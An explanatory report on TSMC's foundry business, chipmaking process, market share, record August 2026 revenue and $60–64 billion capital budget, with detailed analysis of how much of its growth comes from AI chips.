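# TSMC's 2026 capital spending and record August revenue

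## How TSMC makes chips for other companies

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract manufacturer of computer chips, and its factories make most of the processors that train and run AI models. On 2 September 2026, its deputy co-chief operating officer, Cliff Hou, told a conference in Taipei that TSMC's forecast of the machines it needed to buy that year had reached 1.9 times the forecast from the end of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan tech sector should shift to 'made with Taiwan' model* (2026). Eight days later, TSMC (2026) reported record monthly revenue of NT$514.81 billion (about US$16 billion) for August. By then it had raised its 2026 capital budget, which covers factories and machines, from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Anton Shilov pointed out in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* that this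 was a much smaller rise than the one in the machine forecast.

### Foundries and chip designers

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies have designed. TSMC opened in 1987 as the first company to do only that. According to its annual report, it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. It designed none of them and sold none under its own name. Nvidia, AMD and Apple design processors and sell them or devices that contain them, but they own no chip factories (fabs), so they are called "fabless".

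Cost is the main reason companies use a foundry instead of running their own fabs. A fab for the newest chips costs billions of dollars to equip, and most of that cost stays the same whether the machines are busy or idle. A company making only its own products would have to keep the fab full even when a product sold poorly or the next one wasn't ready, then pay for new machines a few years later when the next generation of technology arrived. AMD bore these costs until 2009, when it spun off its fabs as what is now GlobalFoundries. A foundry can fill the same machines with orders from hundreds of customers. TSMC says that serving many markets, including phones, cars and data centres, smooths demand and keeps its fabs well used.

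Trust matters too, because a designer has to give the manufacturer its most valuable work. The Edge Singapore contrasts TSMC's model with that of Samsung and Intel, its main rivals for the newest chips, which also make chips for themselves. Their customers may therefore be ordering from a competitor, as Apple did when it bought its iPhone processors from Samsung, a rival phone maker. TSMC won Apple over in 2014 by promising to build a top-of-the-line fab for it.

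Fabless companies depend on other companies' manufacturing capacity. Engineers fit a design closely to one foundry's process, so moving it to another foundry means redoing much of the work, which can take a year or more. If TSMC is full, Nvidia can't have Samsung make the chip from the same design files.

### From bare wafer to AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor for training or running AI models. Nvidia's Blackwell is a good example because TSMC makes it with a well-established process called 4 nm. Nvidia's engineers use design software to lay out billions of transistors (tiny electronic switches) and the wiring between them, following rules that TSMC supplies. Nvidia sends the finished layout to TSMC as data files. Mask makers use these files to produce masks, which are plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip.

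Manufacturing starts with a bare wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across on which the fab will make many chips at once. A supplier slices it from a long bar of very pure silicon and polishes it until it is extremely smooth, as ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, describes in its introduction to chipmaking. The wafer then enters a loop of steps, each with its own kind of machine, or tool:

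- A deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material, often by letting gases react on its surface in a vacuum chamber.
- A coating tool spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, over the film.
- A lithography machine projects light through a mask. Its optics shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer, and the machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy, as ASML's *Lithography principles* explains. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines.
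- A developing tool washes away part of the resist, which leaves the pattern standing on the film. An etching tool then removes the film wherever the resist no longer protects it.
- At some layers an ion implanter fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts. This is what turns a patch of silicon into part of a transistor.
- Measurement and inspection tools check the width of the lines, the alignment of each layer with the one below, and the surface for defects. Without them a fab might discover a fault only weeks later, after sending thousands more wafers through the same faulty machine.

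Cleaning and polishing tools prepare the surface for the next round. The wafer goes through the loop hundreds of times, according to *How are microchips made?*, an explainer from the Belgian chip research centre imec. The early rounds build the transistors, and the later ones add the metal wiring that connects them.

Making a chip takes thousands of steps and more than three months, according to ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*. Manufacturers call the time from start to finish the cycle time. SemiAnalysis estimated it at about three months for TSMC's 5 nm technology, the family that includes Blackwell's 4 nm process, and longer for 3 nm. Wafers spend a good part of that time waiting for a free tool. A wafer that left a TSMC fab in August 2026 had therefore probably entered it in May or earlier, and orders placed in August could not have added to that month's output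 of finished chips.

Next, a machine called a prober lowers fine needles onto the contacts of each die (a single chip, still part of the wafer), and a tester sends signals through them to find which dies work. The share of dies that work is called the yield. Blackwell's dies are close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so only about sixty fit on a wafer, and one badly placed defect can spoil a large, expensive piece of silicon.

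A saw then cuts the wafer apart, and the good dies go to packaging. For most of the industry's history, packaging meant little more than mounting a chip in a protective case with electrical contacts. An AI accelerator needs more because it has to move huge amounts of data between processor and memory, and long connections waste time and energy. TSMC uses an advanced packaging method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) to shorten them. Bonding tools place the processor dies and stacks of high-speed memory side by side on a thin base with very dense wiring, so that they behave almost as one chip. A Blackwell package holds two processor dies with memory stacks around them. The memory comes from other manufacturers, such as SK Hynix, so Nvidia can't use a finished TSMC wafer until both the memory and a place on a packaging line are available. After a final test, the accelerator goes to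 the companies that assemble servers.

### Process nodes

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), such as 7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm or 2 nm. Smaller numbers mean newer nodes. The number once matched a dimension on the chip, but it has long been only a label, and one company's 3 nm may differ from another's. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area, and each uses less energy to switch, which matters a great deal in a data centre with a limited supply of electricity.

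TSMC calls its 7 nm and newer nodes "advanced". It sells refined versions of a node under separate names, so 4 nm is part of the 5 nm family. Its 2 nm node entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2025 with a new type of transistor, whose channel is a stack of thin silicon sheets instead of the upright silicon fin used at 3 nm. After 2 nm, the node names switch to ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre. TSMC scheduled volume production of A16 for the second half of 2026 and of A14 for 2028.

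TSMC keeps using its older nodes after it introduces a new one. In the third quarter of 2026, 3 nm brought in 33% of TSMC's revenue from wafers, 5 nm 28%, 7 nm 10% and 2 nm 8%, according to the Korean report *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026). These advanced nodes made up 79% of the total, and the other 21% came from older technologies, which still suit many chips for cars and household devices. The AI boom has not depended on the newest node either, since demand for AI chips such as Blackwell fills 5 nm lines that TSMC first opened in 2020.

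### TSMC's share of the market

TSMC took an estimated 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research. Samsung came second with 6%, followed by China's SMIC with 5%, Taiwan's UMC with 4% and GlobalFoundries with 3%. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's second-quarter share at 72.5%, close to Counterpoint's 73%, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reported. TSMC's share of wafers is lower than its share of revenue because it sells the most expensive wafers and has been raising its prices.

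TSMC prefers to measure its share of a broader market it calls Foundry 2.0, which also includes packaging, testing, mask-making and companies such as Intel that make their own chips, but excludes memory chips. Its share of that market was 40% in 2025, up from 34% in 2024.

For the most advanced chips, the usual figure is over 90%. Robyn Klingler-Vidra of King's College London uses it in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (2026), and DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) applies it to the most advanced chips for AI. This figure is looser than the others because it depends on what counts as "most advanced". If only 2 nm chips counted, TSMC was not first to market. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) noted that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on sale in the first quarter of 2026, and it expected the first one from TSMC in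 the third.

Being first has not won Samsung many orders, though. Counterpoint Research still considered better 2 nm yields the key to Samsung's chances with advanced customers, and Samsung's foundry share fell slightly in the third quarter even as its revenue grew. A company that wants hundreds of thousands of large AI chips needs a reliable supply of working dies more than an early launch. Such a company has few alternatives to TSMC, so TSMC's capacity comes close to setting the limit for the whole AI industry.

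### What a fab costs

The main part of a fab is its cleanroom, where machinery holds temperature and humidity steady and filters remove nearly all dust from the air, because a speck far too small to see can ruin a die. People work there in full-body suits, and automatic carriers on overhead rails take the wafers from tool to tool in sealed boxes. The surrounding areas and the floors below hold pumps, gas lines, electrical equipment and plants that make ultrapure water.

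TSMC calls a fab "mini" if it processes about 10,000 wafers a month, "mega" at about 25,000 and "giga" above 100,000. It says the largest fabs are the cheapest to run and finish a wafer the fastest. Together, its fabs could process more than 17 million wafers in 2025, with smaller wafers converted to their 300 mm equivalent.

The tools in an advanced fab usually cost more than the building, cleanroom included. Each wafer returns to the same kinds of machine many times, so a fab needs many copies of each, and some are among the most expensive machines in any industry. In an estimate made before 3 nm production began, SemiAnalysis assumed that every 3 nm wafer would need 30 to 35 exposures on an EUV machine. At 15,000 wafers a month, that comes to roughly half a million exposures, or about 70 an hour for each of ten machines running around the clock. At $150 million apiece, the ten would cost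 $1.5 billion. A giga fab with 100,000 wafers a month would need nearly seventy machines at the same rate, for about $10 billion, not counting tools for deposition, etching or inspection. EUV machines have since become faster and more expensive, so these figures don't reflect today's costs.

Each new node costs more for the same reason. In a later article, SemiAnalysis estimated that the first version of 3 nm uses about 25 EUV layers, almost double the number at 5 nm. If a wafer needs twice as many EUV passes, a fab needs twice as many EUV machines to maintain the same monthly output. The building doesn't have to grow in proportion, and it can outlast several generations of tools. But a finished building adds no capacity until the tools arrive and engineers get them working.

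Capital expenditure (capex) is the money a company spends on long-lived assets, including buildings and tools. Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over the years of its use, so a $150 million machine with an accounting life of five years adds $30 million to the company's costs in each of those years.

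## What the August 2026 revenue record measured

On 10 September 2026, TSMC reported record monthly revenue of NT$514.81 billion for August, up 10.1% from July and 53.3% from the NT$335.77 billion reported for August 2025 (TSMC, 2025). Revenue for January to August was NT$3,386.87 billion, up 39.3%. TSMC did not name customers or products, report profit or the number of wafers, or explain the rise. Analysts attributed it to strong demand for AI and growing orders for new smartphones, according to *TSMC posts record monthly revenue for August on strong AI demand* (Chang and Kao, 2026).

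Revenue is what a company earns from sales before subtracting costs. TSMC generally records a sale when the goods reach the customer, so the August figure covers chips it delivered that month. Because chips take a long time to make, customers had ordered them months earlier.

### Why TSMC reports every month

Most large chip companies, including Nvidia and Intel, report revenue once a quarter, but Article 36 of Taiwan's Securities and Exchange Act requires listed companies to publish each month's revenue by the 10th of the next month. *List concerning what information Publicly-held companies should announce to the public* (2013), from Taiwan's financial regulator, the FSC, includes this requirement. Companies enter the figure in a public online system, where investors can read it weeks before the quarterly accounts appear.

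Taiwan's monthly revenue data go back to the late 1980s, according to TEJ's *上市(櫃)月營收盈餘* (2020), the notes to a Taiwanese financial database. Until the end of 2012, companies had to report revenue only for the parent company. Since January 2013, they have had to report consolidated revenue, which includes subsidiaries.

Accountants review a company's quarterly reports and audit its annual ones, but TSMC marks its monthly revenue figures as unaudited. The figures for July, August and September 2026 still add up to NT$1,494.24 billion, exactly the revenue in TSMC's third-quarter accounts.

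Investors also have to wait for the quarterly accounts to learn about profit, which can move differently from revenue. Third-quarter revenue was 17.6% higher than in the second quarter, but net profit rose only 8.0%, as 박 reported. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, fell because TSMC was shipping more 2 nm chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). Investors could not have seen the lower margin in the monthly revenue figures, which were a record in August and almost the same in September.

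### The monthly figures for 2026

The table's January to August figures come from TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026). The September figures come from 黃 (2026), *台積電營收開獎！9月營收5,118億、年增逾54% 超越Q3財測高標*, and the October figures from 황 (2026), *TSMC, 10월 매출 5869억 대만달러 '역대 최대'⋯전년比 59.7% 급증*.

| Month (2026) | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Change on previous month | Change on a year earlier | New record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
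| January | 401.26 | +19.8% | +36.8% | Yes |
| February | 317.66 | −20.8% | +22.2% | No |
| March | 415.19 | +30.7% | +45.2% | Yes |
| April | 410.73 | −1.1% | +17.5% | No |
| May | 416.98 | +1.5% | +30.1% | Yes |
| June | 442.68 | +6.2% | +67.9% | Yes |
| July | 467.58 | +5.6% | +44.7% | Yes |
| August | 514.81 | +10.1% | +53.3% | Yes |
| September | 511.86 | −0.6% | +54.6% | No |
| October | 586.89 | +14.7% | +59.7% | Yes |

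TSMC's August revenue was its fourth monthly record in a row and its first above NT$500 billion, as TrendForce's *TSMC August Revenue Tops NT$500B for First Time* (2026) noted. September's revenue fell just short of August's, and October's beat it by 14%. TSMC should publish its November figure around 10 December.

Seven of these ten months set a record, which is normal for a company whose revenue is growing by about 40% a year. A new record is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed. The margin over the previous record matters more, and it varied a lot. May beat the previous record, from March, by only 0.4%, while August beat July by 10.1%.

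### Short months and unusual years

Some of the monthly change in revenue comes from the calendar. Fabs run every day, so a month with 31 days has about 3% more production time than one with 30. May's record revenue was 1.5% above April's, but 1.8% lower per day. September's revenue was 0.6% below August's, but 2.7% higher per day. July and August both have 31 days, so the calendar doesn't explain August's rise.

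Delivery dates also affect monthly revenue. If a large batch of finished wafers reaches a customer on 1 September instead of 31 August, the revenue moves from one month to the next, even though TSMC has made and sold the same amount. Revenue fell by 20.8% in February and then rose by 30.7% in March. February's shorter length accounts for only about half of that fall, but the rest is not evidence of a brief collapse in demand. Quarterly totals remove most of this noise because few deliveries fall close to the end of a quarter.

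Comparing a month with the same month a year earlier removes the effect of month length, but the result also reflects anything unusual about the earlier month. June's growth of 67.9% is the highest in the table, but June 2025 was a weak month. TSMC's growth rates imply that revenue fell from about NT$321 billion in May 2025 to about NT$264 billion in June 2025. Compared with May 2025, June 2026 revenue was up 38%. April's growth of 17.5% looks low mainly because April 2025 was strong, at about NT$350 billion. TSMC (2026) reported growth of 36.0% for the whole second quarter, which describes the period far better than either month's rate.

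August 2025 revenue was 3.9% higher than July's and slightly higher than September's, so a low base explains little of the 53.3% increase.

### The season for new phones

Apple usually launches its new iPhones in September, and TSMC makes the processors in the months before. In 2026 the iPhone 18 Pro, the Pro Max and the new iPhone Duo used the A20 Pro, which TSMC makes at 2 nm. TrendForce described the launch as a major boost for TSMC and reported that Apple's early stock-building for the new phones had already supported second-quarter sales.

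In TSMC's quarterly accounts, 2 nm rose from 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter to 8% in the third. If wafers' share of total revenue held steady, 2 nm accounted for roughly a third of the growth between the two quarters. That makes it hard to credit the whole summer rise to AI. It doesn't measure the iPhone's contribution, because other customers also buy 2 nm wafers and phones also contain chips from older nodes.

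Phones mattered even more in the same quarter of 2025. Smartphone revenue rose 19% from the previous quarter, while revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators, was flat, according to the summary in BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. TSMC publishes this breakdown only quarterly, so outsiders can't calculate it for August alone.

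TSMC's monthly revenue followed the same pattern from August to October in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it rose 3.9% in August, fell 1.4% in September and rose 11.0% in October, to NT$367.47 billion (TSMC, 2025). In 2026 the changes were 10.1%, −0.6% and 14.7%. *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (黃, 2026) attributed the October 2026 increase to the iPhone season and demand for AI chips and advanced nodes.

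A fall in November would also fit the seasonal pattern. Revenue dropped 6.5% from October to November 2025, according to insideHPC's *TSMC November Revenue up 25% YoY* (2025). A drop of the same size this year would leave November revenue at about NT$549 billion, still nearly 7% above August.

Year-on-year growth is a better guide here because both Augusts came just before an iPhone launch. But it removes the seasonal effect completely only if iPhones bring in the same share of revenue each year. In 2026 the iPhone's chips moved to a newer, more expensive node, so some of August's 53.3% growth may still come from phones.

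### The exchange rate

TSMC sells mostly in US dollars but reports its monthly revenue in Taiwan dollars, so the same sales produce a higher figure when the US dollar buys more Taiwan dollars. Its forecasts avoid this problem because TSMC gives them only in US dollars, according to Reuters' *TSMC posts forecast-beating Q3 revenue surge on AI boom* (2025).

The effect was large in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue rose by 50.9% in Taiwan dollars but by 41.2% in US dollars, to $46.72 billion, and Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, put the gap down to currency movements. Its size follows from dividing one growth factor by the other:

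1.509 ÷ 1.412 ≈ 1.07

The US dollar therefore bought about 7% more Taiwan dollars than a year before. TSMC's revenue totals show the same change. TSMC (2025) reported NT$989.92 billion, or $33.10 billion, for the third quarter of 2025, which is NT$29.9 per US dollar. A year later the rate was NT$32.0. At the old rate, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have been about NT$97 billion lower. That difference is almost a fifth of the year-on-year increase.

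TSMC doesn't publish monthly revenue in US dollars. If the 7% applied to August as it did to the quarter, growth of 53.3% in Taiwan dollars was about 43% in US dollars. The record doesn't depend on the exchange rate, though, because the average rate moved only about 1% between the second and third quarters of 2026, far less than revenue rose from July to August.

Exchange rates also account for nearly all of the apparent acceleration in TSMC's growth. In the third quarter of 2025, a stronger Taiwan dollar reduced revenue growth to 30.3% in Taiwan dollars, compared with 40.8% in US dollars. A year later, a weaker Taiwan dollar raised growth to 51% in Taiwan dollars, compared with 41.2% in US dollars.

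News organizations often convert TSMC's monthly revenue into US dollars themselves, and the exchange rate they use can change how the total compares with the company's forecast. In October 2025, Reuters added up the third quarter's monthly figures and got $32.47 billion, near the middle of TSMC's forecast of $31.8–33.0 billion. A week later, TSMC reported $33.10 billion, just above the top of that range.

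October 2026 needs a similar but smaller currency correction. Eastmoney's *台积电营收增长再加速！10月猛增60% 先进芯片需求持续火热* (2026) compared October's growth of 59.7% with about 51% in the third quarter, both in Taiwan dollars, and concluded that TSMC's growth was speeding up. The Taiwan dollar had already weakened to about NT$31.0 per US dollar by the last quarter of 2025, so the currency explains less of October's increase. At the NT$31.8 that TSMC assumed for the last quarter of 2026, October's growth was about 56% in US dollars. EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026) used a rate of nearly NT$33, which would lower it to about 50%. Both results are well above the third quarter's 41.2%. One month is weak evidence that growth is speeding up, but TSMC's forecast for the whole quarter also implies growth of at least 55% in US dollars.

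## How much of TSMC's growth comes from AI

In reports about TSMC, "AI demand" can mean sales of AI accelerators, sales of all chips in TSMC's high-performance computing (HPC) category, or people's use of AI services. In 2025, accelerators brought in less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue and HPC more than half, so AI's share of the growth depends heavily on which measure is used.

### What TSMC counts as AI

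TSMC divides its revenue into "platforms" by what the chips are for: high-performance computing (HPC), smartphones, connected devices, cars and consumer electronics. HPC, the largest, includes AI accelerators, the central processors (CPUs) that run ordinary software in servers, and the networking chips that move data between machines. It also includes desktop and laptop processors, even entry-level ones, as TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history* pointed out. HPC revenue therefore includes both Nvidia's Blackwell and processors for cheap laptops.

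TSMC defines accelerators as graphics processors (GPUs) and custom chips that train or run AI models in data centres. In October, its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, confirmed that the definition excludes server CPUs, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026). The quarterly accounts don't show accelerator revenue separately, but Wei put it at a "high-teens" percentage of 2025 revenue in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Total revenue was $122 billion, so accelerators brought in about $21–23 billion. High-performance computing (HPC), the category that includes accelerators, brought in 58% of the total, or about $71 billion, so accelerators made up only about 30% of HPC revenue.

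One outside estimate is much higher than TSMC's. The Next Platform's *TSMC Is Running Ahead Of Forecasts On AI Growth* attributes 53.9% of HPC revenue in the third quarter of 2025, or $10.16 billion, to chips for training and running AI. That quarterly figure is nearly half of what TSMC's percentage implies for the whole year. The Next Platform either includes more kinds of chip than TSMC does or overestimates their sales.

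The use of AI services has grown far faster than any of these sales figures. A common measure is the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Google processed 330 times as many in May 2026 as in May 2024, according to the investment research firm I/O Fund's *Token Growth is Surging*. TSMC's revenue in US dollars only doubled from the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2026. In October 2025, Wei attributed this kind of gap to newer nodes and better chip designs, which let customers process more tokens with the same amount of silicon, according to the Taiwanese news site cnyes. A token from a small model also takes much less computing than one from a large model. Token counts are therefore good evidence that people are using AI more, but they can't be used to predict how many wafers TSMC will sell.

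### The forecast for accelerators

In 2025, TSMC forecast that accelerator revenue would grow by a mid-40s percentage a year from 2024 to 2029. In January 2026, it raised the forecast to a mid-to-high-50s percentage. Over five years, growth of 45% a year multiplies revenue by 6.4, and growth of 57% multiplies it by 9.5. TSMC expected total revenue to grow by nearly 25% a year over the same period, which would roughly triple it. Under the higher accelerator forecast, accelerators' share of revenue would also roughly triple.

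The January figures are still TSMC's latest, and they are probably too low. When asked for an update in July, Wei gave no number but called the growth "stronger than what we said before", according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In October, he said the accelerator forecast "probably will be higher", EconoTimes reported.

Total revenue is already far ahead of January's five-year forecast. It grew 35.9% in 2025, and TSMC expects about 44% growth in 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the October earnings call. After those two years, growth of about 16% a year from 2027 to 2029 would be enough to meet the forecast.

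### Growth by type of chip

HPC brought in 61% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*, and 66% in the second. In the third quarter, HPC brought in 68% and smartphones 21%, 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. Multiplying these percentages by total revenue gives approximate sales for each platform. The table includes the third quarter of 2025 for comparison.

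| Platform | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Share of growth since Q2 2026 | Share of growth since Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC | $18.9bn | $26.5bn | $31.8bn | 80% | 95% |
| Smartphones | $9.9bn | $8.8bn | $9.8bn | 15% | −1% |
| Everything else | $4.3bn | $4.8bn | $5.1bn | 5% | 6% |
| Total | $33.1bn | $40.2bn | $46.7bn | 100% | 100% |

HPC's share of the growth from the second to the third quarter is its own increase divided by the total increase:

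(31.77 − 26.53) ÷ (46.72 − 40.20) ≈ 0.80

TSMC rounds the platform shares to whole percentages, so from the shares alone, HPC could have supplied between 74% and 87% of the growth. TSMC's growth rates for each platform narrow that range. HPC revenue rose 22% and smartphone revenue 10%, both in Taiwan dollars, according to AlphaSense. Those rates fit the rounded shares only if HPC supplied roughly 80–85% of the growth and smartphones about 12%.

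Phones also lift TSMC's revenue more in the third quarter than in any other. From the first quarter to the second, smartphone revenue fell 4%, and HPC accounted for all of TSMC's growth.

Year-over-year growth excludes the iPhone's seasonal effect, and phones contributed almost nothing to it. Smartphone revenue was flat in US dollars and rose by about NT$17 billion in Taiwan dollars, or 3% of the total increase. The iPhone's move to a more expensive node therefore explains very little of the quarter's growth, and probably little of August's.

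### How much of HPC is AI

HPC's 95% share of TSMC's growth is an upper limit for AI in data centres, because some of that growth may have come from PC processors and servers that don't run AI. If AI chips still made up 53.9% of HPC revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as in The Next Platform's model for 2025, AI revenue would have risen by $6.9 billion, from $10.2 billion to $17.1 billion. This lower estimate is about half of TSMC's growth over the year.

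The true figure is probably well above half, since AI's share of HPC has probably risen. PC makers are struggling with expensive memory, and in January Wei expected hardly any growth in PC unit sales. In July, TSMC said rising component prices were hurting consumer markets while AI demand was "extremely robust".

TSMC's narrower definition of accelerators gives a much lower result. If accelerator revenue grew 57% in 2026, in line with the January forecast, it would rise by about $12.5 billion. TSMC's total revenue is on course to rise by about $54 billion, so accelerators would account for a little under a quarter of the growth. Accelerator revenue would have to more than double in 2026 to account for half. It may be doing so, since the forecast is a five-year average that TSMC expects to beat. The accelerator figure also leaves out server CPUs and networking chips, which have been growing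 because of AI too.

### Why AI agents need ordinary processors

A chatbot answers a question mostly by running a model on accelerators. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, and much of the work between runs of the model is ordinary computing. To fix a bug in a program, for example, an agent might search the code, open several files, change a few lines and run the tests. Accelerators run the model that chooses each step, while CPUs run the searches and tests and return the results to the model. One request can start dozens of these rounds, so a data centre that serves many agents needs more CPUs per accelerator than one that serves only chatbots.

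In July, Wei described a "resurgence" of CPUs in AI data centres. TSMC benefits whichever CPU design wins, because it makes chips for nearly all the companies that design server CPUs. These CPUs use the same advanced nodes as accelerators, so TSMC and its customers have to divide the available wafers between the two types of chip. Forkast described the result as a shortage spreading from GPUs to CPUs and other components.

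Networking chips have been tied to AI for longer. A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so engineers spread it over many, which constantly exchange results while the model runs. Switches and other networking chips carry that traffic within a rack of servers and between racks. Agents add to this traffic by sending data between accelerators, CPUs and storage. When an analyst asked in January about "non-AI" products such as networking chips and general servers, Wei replied that they were related to AI.

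AI's share of TSMC's revenue can't be calculated precisely, because the same server CPU may run tests for an AI agent in the morning and a company's payroll in the afternoon, and TSMC records a single sale for both uses.

### More wafers, newer nodes and higher prices

TSMC's revenue can grow because it sells more wafers, because customers move to newer nodes with more expensive wafers, or because it charges more for the same wafer. The breakdown of wafer revenue by node helps separate these causes. The last column of this table assumes that wafers brought in the same share of total revenue in both quarters.

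| Node | Share of wafer revenue, Q2 2026 | Share of wafer revenue, Q3 2026 | Share of growth in wafer revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 3% | 8% | 39% |
| 3 nm | 30% | 33% | 51% |
| 5 nm | 33% | 28% | −3% |
| 7 nm | 11% | 10% | 4% |
| Older nodes | 23% | 21% | 9% |

The two newest nodes supplied nine tenths of the growth. In the third quarter, 3 nm overtook 5 nm as TSMC's largest source of wafer revenue. According to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026), analysts had expected this to happen as production increased for Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell.

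The split between 2 nm and 3 nm revenue does not match the split between phones and AI. Revenue from 2 nm rose by about $2.2 billion between the two quarters, while smartphone revenue rose by less than $1 billion, partly because Apple moved its newest iPhone processors from 3 nm to 2 nm, which added 2 nm sales but replaced 3 nm ones. The move also left more room on the 3 nm lines for AI chips. AI-related wafers make up just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026, and SemiAnalysis projects that share will reach 86%, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

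Estimating how many more wafers TSMC sold also requires prices, which it doesn't publish. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that a 5 nm wafer sells for about $17,500 and a 3 nm wafer for $20,000. At those prices, a customer who moves from 5 nm to 3 nm pays only 14% more per wafer. Yet 3 nm revenue doubled between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, from about $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion. If prices stayed the same, TSMC's sales of 3 nm wafers rose from about 330,000 a quarter to about 660,000.

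Combined revenue from 3 nm and 5 nm wafers rose about 40% over the year. If the price at each node stayed constant, the number of wafers sold rose about 38%, and the shift from 5 nm to 3 nm raised the average price by only 2%. Most of the growth at these nodes therefore came from selling more wafers. Price increases would lower the wafer estimate, but only very large ones would reverse this conclusion. Even if TSMC charged 10% more for 3 nm wafers than a year earlier, it sold about 80% more of them.

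The wafer counts are rough because Epoch AI uses one price for all customers and quarters. SemiAnalysis's count of 3 nm wafers for the third quarter of 2025 was about 10% lower. However, TSMC did report higher wafer shipments in the third quarter of 2026. AlphaSense noted that TSMC gave these as the main reason its average inventory holding time fell to 82 days, from 87 a quarter earlier. Including 2 nm also makes the effect of newer nodes larger, because 2 nm wafers cost more than 3 nm wafers.

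Wafers account for somewhat less than nine tenths of TSMC's revenue, and much of the rest comes from packaging. Advanced packaging brought in about 8% of revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025. In January, TSMC expected a low-teens percentage in 2026, which would be around $20 billion if total revenue grows as it now forecasts. Demand for AI accelerators is also the main reason for the growth in packaging revenue, because they need far more elaborate packaging than most chips.

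### A few large customers

TSMC doesn't publish sales to named customers, so their shares of revenue come from outside estimates. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* projected that Nvidia would overtake Apple as TSMC's largest customer in 2026. It put Nvidia at about $33 billion, or 22% of revenue, and Apple at about $27 billion, or 18%. It also projected that Nvidia's purchases would grow by 47% and Apple's by 20%.

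These projections imply total revenue of about $150 billion, but TSMC's latest forecast implies about $176 billion. At least some customers must be buying much more than Creative Strategies expected. The ranking of the two companies is more believable than the exact percentages because it fits HPC's rapid growth and flat smartphone revenue.

In July, an analyst suggested that TSMC's five largest customers made up a larger share of its business than ever, and asked about the risk. Wei was not concerned and replied that there were "a lot of new players in the AI industry", according to TSMC. New customers make TSMC less dependent on Nvidia, but reduce its dependence on AI only if they sell to different buyers or for different uses.

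Revenue by region adds little information about AI's contribution. North American customers supplied 78% of revenue in the second quarter, but w.media's *TSMC raises 2026 capital budget to US$ 64 billion* (2026) pointed out that this reflects where the buyers are incorporated, and their chips may end up in data centres elsewhere.

A list of TSMC's direct customers would also make its business look more varied than it is. Google develops its own accelerators with Broadcom, and Amazon develops its own with help from companies such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI. Both also buy accelerators from Nvidia. If one large cloud company cut its spending, several of TSMC's customers could reduce their orders at the same time.

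## TSMC's 2026 capital budget of $60–64 billion

TSMC expects to spend $60–64 billion in 2026 on fabs, tools and other long-lived assets. That is about 50% more than the $40.9 billion it spent in 2025 and more than twice the $29.8 billion it spent in 2024. Some headlines, including w.media's, gave the budget as $64 billion, which is the top of the range. TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September 2026.

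### Budgets, approvals, orders and payments

The capital budget is a forecast of what TSMC will pay during the calendar year. TSMC announces it in January and updates it at each quarterly earnings call.

TSMC's board also approves capital appropriations, which are funds for long-term projects. In 2026 it approved $44.96 billion in February, $31.28 billion in May, $29.44 billion in August and $40.93 billion in November. The total is about $146.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026). That is more than twice the capital budget, but an approval can cover spending in later years. November's approval includes research equipment, routine capital spending and leases for 2027, according to 金融界's *台积电董事会批准约409.27亿美元资本预算 用于长期产能扩张* (2026).

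The approvals also vary a lot between meetings. In November 2025 the board approved only $14.98 billion, according to the copy of TSMC's notice on Design & Reuse. One large approval is therefore weak evidence that TSMC is expanding faster, though four in a year are stronger evidence.

News reports often call these approvals "capital budgets" too. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC approves US$31.38 billion capital budget for expansion* used the term in May, a month after TSMC had said it would spend close to $56 billion in 2026. Reading the headline figure as the year's budget would wrongly suggest that TSMC had cut its plans almost in half.

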